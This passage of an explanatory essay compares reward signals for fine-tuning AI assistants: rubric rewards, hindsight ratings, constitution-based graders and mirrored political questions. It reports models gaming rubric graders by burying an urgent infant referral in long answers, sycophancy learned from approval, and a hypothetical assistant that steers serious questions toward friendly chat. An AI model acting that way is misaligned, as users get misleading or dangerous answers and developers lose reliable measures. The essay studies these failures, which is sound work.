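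$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{1000}} \approx 1.2\%$$

That is precise enough to tell whether the next version is much worse. But if only one question in a hundred is about elections, the sample will contain about ten of them, far too few. Auditors would need to sample extra answers on subjects where errors do the most harm.

### How do the AI companies' rules compare with a broadcaster's?

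Anthropic's constitution for Claude resembles a broadcaster's mandate. It gives guidance on flattery and reliance, and it compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people with opposing politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and keep its political opinions to itself. But where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it, which is close to what Ofcom means by "due" impartiality.

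The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Its other four values are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Within limits OpenAI sets, the assistant should serve what people value and treat their instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of it. This gives more weight to the user's own judgement than the BBC's Charter does, and it answers much of Mill's objection. An instruction also differs from a rating. People who ask whether their business plan will work have told the assistant what they want to know, even if they later give the honest answer a thumbs-down.

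The same revision removed much of the detailed guidance on style, because OpenAI thinks more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. That is reasonable, but broad values are harder for an outsider to check. "Due impartiality" in broadcasting is similarly hard to check, but each time Ofcom decides a complaint and explains why, editors and viewers learn a little more about what the phrase requires. AI companies have no comparable body of public decisions about whether particular answers were fair or honest.

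Anthropic and OpenAI also have no outside regulator for these duties. They write their own rules, decide how to train on them, judge whether their models comply, and can change the rules at any time. The BBC can't rewrite its Charter, and it doesn't make the final decision on complaints about its impartiality. Outsiders can test AI assistants, as the EBU and the BBC did for answers about news, but they can't require a company to fix the problems they find.

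AI companies also have no public remit. The BBC must serve all audiences, including people who would never be profitable customers, such as Scottish Gaelic speakers. A company can promise to benefit humanity and still drop a language or limit its most accurate model to subscribers. Its rules cover how the assistant should treat its users, but they don't oblige the company to serve everyone else.

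Copying Ofcom wouldn't be enough, though. Broadcasts are public, so a political party that thinks a bulletin was unfair can watch it again and complain, but each user of an assistant sees only their own answers. If a chatbot gives voters in one region the wrong registration deadline, there may be no one who can see the pattern. A regulator would therefore need to test assistants itself or have access to samples of real answers with personal details removed, instead of waiting for complaints.

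Such a regulator would also have power over what millions of people hear about their own government. The comparison by Soroka and colleagues is a warning, since the public broadcaster with the weakest legal independence was the one whose viewers knew less. A government that wanted fair answers about politics would have to give the regulator secure funding and keep ministers from hiring and firing its leaders. It could also limit the regulator to checking whether companies follow their published rules, so that officials never decide which political answers are correct.

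## Which other signals can replace or correct ratings in fine-tuning?

A written mandate changes an assistant's behaviour only once someone turns it into a number that training can increase. Besides bridging scores, developers can use checklists written by experts, judgements made after the user has seen the outcome, an AI grader that applies written principles, or comparisons between the assistant's own answers. All of these have improved models in experiments, but they also have faults that training can make worse.

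### How do physicians' checklists become a reward?

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, usually written by experts, for grading an answer. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built its medical benchmark, HealthBench, with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion has a statement, a positive or negative point value, and a verdict on whether the answer met it. For example, an answer about a child's rash might gain points for asking about fever and lose points for recommending an unsafe drug.

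Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such checklists into a training signal. An AI judge decides whether answer $y$ to question $x$ meets each criterion, so that $c_j$ is 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

An AI model wrote a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, avoiding a known pitfall 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In another version, the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single mark. This version did best, beating a judge with no checklist by up to 31% on HealthBench.

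Both the checklist format and the reference answers helped. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a small model trained with the plain judge scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge was given a reference answer, and to 32.0% when it was given a checklist that an AI model had written without one. Checklists based on reference answers raised the score to 35.9%, and checklists written by physicians did no better, at 34.8%. Using reference answers also takes less expert time, because an expert can write one good answer much faster than a dozen weighted criteria.

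Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements and found split verdicts in 22.5% of cases. Since physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, two who gave verdicts at random at that rate would disagree in

$$2 \times 0.77 \times 0.23 \approx 35\%$$

of cases, so the real rate is only about a third lower than chance. Hardly any of the variation came from some physicians being stricter than others. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the question was ambiguous or left out context, but didn't rise when the medicine itself was uncertain. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, the disputed answers were often plausible ones that left emergency thresholds or follow-up plans implicit.

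Physicians also write different rubrics. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), the rankings that different clinicians' rubrics gave the same outputs had a typical rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.38 to 0.57. Ignoring ties, two such rubrics would agree on the better of two outputs about 69% to 79% of the time. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for setting weights by hand, without explaining why one point matters more than another or linking the weights to medical evidence. A reward based on one physician's rubric therefore partly reflects that physician's opinion, though it is a much better informed opinion than most patients have.

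### What goes wrong when a model trains on a rubric?

A weak grader makes mistakes that the model learns to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models check each criterion that the grader newly credited a model with satisfying. During medical training, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. A common mistake was to give credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

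Better grading didn't solve the problem, though. When the three strong models judged answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions, but without the rubric they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer could mislead, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while only 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out.

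Adding up the points makes this worse, because minor advice can make up for missing the most important decision. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained this way answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral to a doctor. Across the test, training raised the model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether it stated an emergency referral clearly, from 54.1 to 26.0. Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped.

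The researchers' remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only when an answer meets the whole group. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$, and group $k$ has weight $w_k$, the reward becomes

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

One failure makes the product zero, so other advice in the same group can't make up for it. Each group also has a *failure clause*, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the rubric score, but the model still did much worse on those criteria than before any training.

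Rubrics also miss errors that nobody anticipated. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted single errors in medical answers and graded the original and faulty versions. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high left the score practically unchanged. Across three benchmarks, a tie was the most common result. On HealthBench, the original answer beat the faulty one only 60% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Clinicians who reviewed a sample thought most of the errors would change the diagnosis or treatment.

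Checking claims against search results flagged the planted error in about 78% of 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, though some of those answers may have contained errors too. A developer who used the check to reject answers automatically would probably discard many good ones.

These faults make it hard to tell whether a model that outscores doctors on a rubric has better judgement or mentions more of what the rubric lists. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric in Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues' *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI's clinical assistant scored 59.0 on this benchmark, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. But in *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark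 of Chinese online consultations, physicians who had time to deliberate outscored the strongest model.

### Can users judge better after seeing what happens?

A *hindsight rating* is a rating the user gives after seeing the real or simulated consequences of an answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested ratings based on simulated consequences in *RLHS*, using a shopping assistant. The assistant could see which features each product had, but the customer had to ask.

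The researchers first trained assistants on the judgements of a simulated customer. In one version, the customer compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In the other, the customer first decided what to buy, and a language model simulated the result, for example that the new television lacked the 8K resolution the customer needed. The customer chose the better conversation after learning this result.

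In simplified notation, $y$ is the assistant's answer, $a$ is what the user does next, $s$ is the true state of the world and $U$ is the benefit to the user. The two kinds of rating are

$$\text{immediate} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid y)}[U(s,a)], \qquad \text{hindsight} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,a)]$$

The user's belief $b$ depends on the answer, so an assistant can raise the immediate rating by making the user too optimistic. The simulator's estimate $P$ may be wrong about a television, but the assistant can't change it by praising the television, because the estimate doesn't depend on the answer.

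Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. True benefit was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight |
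|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the first assistant ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing, yet its initial ratings were about as high as the second's. This result is the best direct evidence that changing when people judge an answer can improve an assistant with almost no loss of approval.

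Shopping suits the method unusually well, because a specification settles whether a television has 8K resolution. For a question about a strange headache, the simulator would need reliable information on how often such headaches are serious, and a developer could use that information to check the answer directly. People who bought nothing also learned nothing new before their second rating, so that rating would not penalize an assistant that had talked them out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more adaptable simulations.

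### Why are real outcomes hard to use?

Training on real outcomes avoids the simulator's mistakes. In Kongsilp's airline tests, a model trained on whether it completed the task did far better than one trained on customers' thanks. But those results were available the same day, while exam marks arrive after months and depend on hundreds of the assistant's answers, as well as on the teacher, the family and how well the student slept.

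The size of this problem is easy to estimate. In Google's trial in Sierra Leone, an AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. With the formula used earlier for experiments on social media, detecting an effect of that size takes about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.26^2} \approx 230$$

students in each group. Now suppose that each student received 100 answers and that every answer contributed equally. One answer's effect is then a hundredth as large, and because the formula squares the effect, detecting it takes 10,000 times as many students, or about 2.3 million in each group.

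A company could give all 100 answers the same reward, based on the student's final mark, and hope the noise averages out over many students. But this would reward useless answers that happened to go to good students. The company might also have replaced the model that wrote the answers by the time the marks arrived.

Follow-up surveys are quicker, but many users won't reply, and those whose colds cleared up on their own may still credit the antibiotic they took. Delayed outcomes are more useful for comparing an assistant's habits than for judging single answers. For example, a company could randomly assign students to a tutor that makes them attempt each problem first or to one that explains immediately. If the first group did better on the exam, the company could reward that habit in every later answer without waiting for more exams.

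### Does an AI grader with written principles avoid the faults of ratings?

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turns Anthropic's constitution for Claude into a reward with separate, adjustable parts. A language model broke the document into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. The researchers used 89 of these, partly to reduce the amount of grading. Each of three small models scored several answers on every criterion and ranked the answers according to the constitution. The researchers then found the criterion weights that best reproduced the rankings. To train a model, they used the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as a supervised example.

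The reward fitted to the AI graders' rankings included an incentive for sycophancy, even though the constitution contains a warning against flattery. The graders were language models that had been through their own post-training, so they may have learned this bias from human preferences. Written principles don't remove a bias from the model that applies them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges can also miss the error a user complained about and favour better style instead.

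When a reward is built from separate criteria, a developer can see an unwanted incentive, such as one for sycophancy, and reverse it. When Gaebler and colleagues penalised sycophancy, the trained models became much less sensitive to the user's stated opinion, even on topics outside the training data. They also tested preference labels with a deliberate gender bias. Ordinary reward models largely copied the bias, while the reward built from criteria passed on much less of it. A reward that only adds up named criteria has few ways to favour a trait that isn't among them.

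A company that can adjust the reward weights still has to choose them. Increasing the reward for fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful, and changing another setting moved their political arguments to the left or right. If the company published its weights, outsiders could object to them more easily than to a bias hidden in a million ratings.

A grader can't tell from one answer whether the assistant is being sycophantic or agrees because the user is right. Gaebler and colleagues therefore had the model answer the same question again without the user's opinion and checked whether the substance changed. This method requires extra answers for every prompt, but nobody has to know the correct answer.

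### Can mirrored questions make an assistant politically fair?

The same kind of comparison can detect political bias. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models the same request about subjects from opposite political sides. GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined a "blanket attack" and offered to discuss particular practices. A user who saw only one of these answers could find it reasonable and would have little reason to give it a low rating.

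Phan and colleagues scored two kinds of consistency. Sentiment consistency measures whether a model frames both sides alike, without adding warnings or doubts to only one. Helpfulness consistency measures whether it gives full answers to both. They report that training for sentiment consistency alone makes a model hedge and refuse, while training for helpfulness consistency alone makes it adopt the request's slant.

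They trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 500 prompts of each type. For the prompts about framing, an AI judge compared the model's answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gave the highest mark to answers midway between them. The reward was this mark multiplied by a helpfulness score. An evasive answer that scores 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness therefore gets 0, whereas averaging the two scores would give it 0.5.

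| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, the best other model tested | 47.4% | 87.6% |

No person rated any answers, so the result is cheap to reproduce. One AI model graded answers during training and a different one did the final grading, which makes the result somewhat harder to dismiss as a quirk of one judge. But both judges were checking for the same 38 manipulation techniques, so the trained model had an advantage over models that hadn't been trained for this test.

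Mirrored questions can reveal unequal treatment, but the method assumes that both subjects deserve the same treatment. If one politician has a fraud conviction and the other doesn't, fair answers about them will differ, and the judge may mistake the difference for bias. A model could also pass by making the same factual error about both sides, so someone still has to check the facts.

An assistant that writes neutral answers may also be neutral only on the surface. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's post-training. Asked to complete "Medicare for All would", the model called it a disaster before post-training and described it neutrally afterward. Tam also scored 84 prompts along an internal direction that separates Republican from Democratic text. Post-training shrank the range of scores from 1.75 to 0.40, but the direction remained, and in earlier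 work amplifying it made the post-trained model write partisan text again. Tam suggests that inferring and amplifying a user's political identity could have the same effect.

A model has to know how partisans talk to be able to describe them fairly, so having this knowledge isn't a fault. Tam also studied only one small model from 2024, which wasn't trained for consistency. The result is mainly a reason to test neutrality in conversations where the user has revealed which party they support, as well as on isolated questions.

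### How can a developer combine these signals?

A developer can check answers for accuracy first and let users choose only among those that pass, as with the essay on the First World War. This requires new ratings, because users gave the existing ones to unchecked answers.

If the only data available are flawed, a developer can tell the model about the flaw. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. The model treated mirrored requests even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% when the training had no labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels undid slightly less than half of the damage. In a second experiment, on simple sums, labels describing how much the judge rewarded agreement cut the rate of accepting wrong answers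 from 47.9% to 21.6%. However, three of the nine runs didn't improve.

Approval can also be a limit instead of a goal. If $Q$ is quality by some other measure and $A$ is approval, the developer maximises average quality while keeping average approval above a floor $c$:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[Q] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[A] \ge c$$

In practice, training would maximise $Q + \lambda A$, raising $\lambda$ when average approval falls below the floor and lowering it towards zero when approval is well above it. This removes the incentive for more flattery once enough users are satisfied. Because the floor applies to the average, the assistant can still give individual users unwelcome news.

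The most flexible method lets the weights depend on the domain. With $r_k$ for each signal and $d$ for the domain of the question, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k(d)\, r_k(x,y)$$

Meta's experiment with heart reactions gave each reward a fixed weight throughout a training run. The rewards need to vary by similar amounts, or the one that varies most between answers will have more influence than its weight suggests.

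### One question, three answers

Suppose a parent writes late in the evening that their seven-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C but is feeding well, and asks whether it can wait until morning. A baby this young with a fever needs urgent medical assessment. The assistant has three candidate answers:

- **Reassuring** calls fevers common and usually harmless, and suggests phoning the doctor in the morning.
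- **Exhaustive** covers thermometers, clothing, feeding and warning signs at length, and mentions in its eighth paragraph that young babies need to be seen at once.
- **Direct** opens by telling the parent to have the baby seen tonight, and briefly explains why.

The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10. The clinician's rubric gives five points for saying that the baby must be seen tonight and one point for each of five smaller pieces of advice. The Reassuring answer includes three of the smaller pieces, the Exhaustive answer all five, and the Direct answer two. A stricter version of the rubric has a failure clause that cancels the five points if the answer buries the urgent advice.

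For the hindsight rating, suppose that one such baby in ten has a serious infection. After Reassuring, the nine families whose babies recover give it 9 and the tenth gives it 0, for an average of 8.1. After Direct, nine families spend a tiring and unnecessary night in hospital and give it 7, while the tenth gives it 10, for an average of 7.3. Half of the parents who get Exhaustive notice the urgent advice, so its average is 7.7, halfway between the other two. Alternatively, the developer could show each parent all ten outcomes together and ask how good the advice was.

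| Signal | Reassuring | Exhaustive | Direct | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User rating at the time | 9 | 7 | 6 | Reassuring |
| Clinician rubric, points added up | 3 | 10 | 7 | Exhaustive |
| Clinician rubric with failure clause | 3 | 5 | 7 | Direct |
| Hindsight, one outcome per parent | 8.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 | Reassuring |
| Hindsight, all ten outcomes shown | 1 | 4 | 9 | Direct |
| Mix weighted for health | 3.0 | 4.9 | 7.5 | Direct |

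The mix gives 0.6 to the stricter rubric, 0.3 to the hindsight rating with all ten outcomes and 0.1 to the immediate rating. Direct's score is

$$0.6 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 6 = 7.5$$

Sensible weights aren't enough if the signals are badly designed. With the same weights on the simpler rubric and hindsight rating, Exhaustive would beat Direct 9.0 to 7.0. If the developer also required a minimum user rating, that threshold would need to be set carefully. With a minimum of 5, Direct would pass and win on quality, but a minimum of 6.5 would exclude Direct, and Exhaustive would win.

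### What if the classifier gets the domain wrong?

Domain weights work only if a classifier recognises the domain. The same parent might write, "She's hot and grizzly and I'm so tired, tell me it'll be OK." A classifier could take this for a request for emotional support. For such requests, a developer might reasonably give the user's rating a weight of 0.8 and the other two signals 0.1 each. Reassuring would then score 7.6 and Direct 6.4, so the system would favour the dangerous answer.

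The developer can reduce this risk by averaging the two sets of weights instead of picking one. If the classifier gives a probability $p$ that the question is about health, Direct beats Reassuring when

$$7.5p + 6.4(1-p) > 3.0p + 7.6(1-p)$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above about 21%. The classifier needs only a reasonable suspicion that the message concerns health, whereas picking the likelier domain would require a probability above 50%.

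Many conversations also cross several domains. A man who asks for help with his monthly budget may mention that he has been skipping insulin doses to save money. If the classifier labels the whole conversation as finance, no clinician's rubric will apply to the most important sentence in it. The developer could classify each message separately, but the assistant can also shift a long conversation from one domain to another. An assistant that scores better in friendly chat, where approval has more weight, might learn to turn serious questions into friendly chat. Classifying only the user's messages would make this harder, though users tend to go along with the assistant's shifts.
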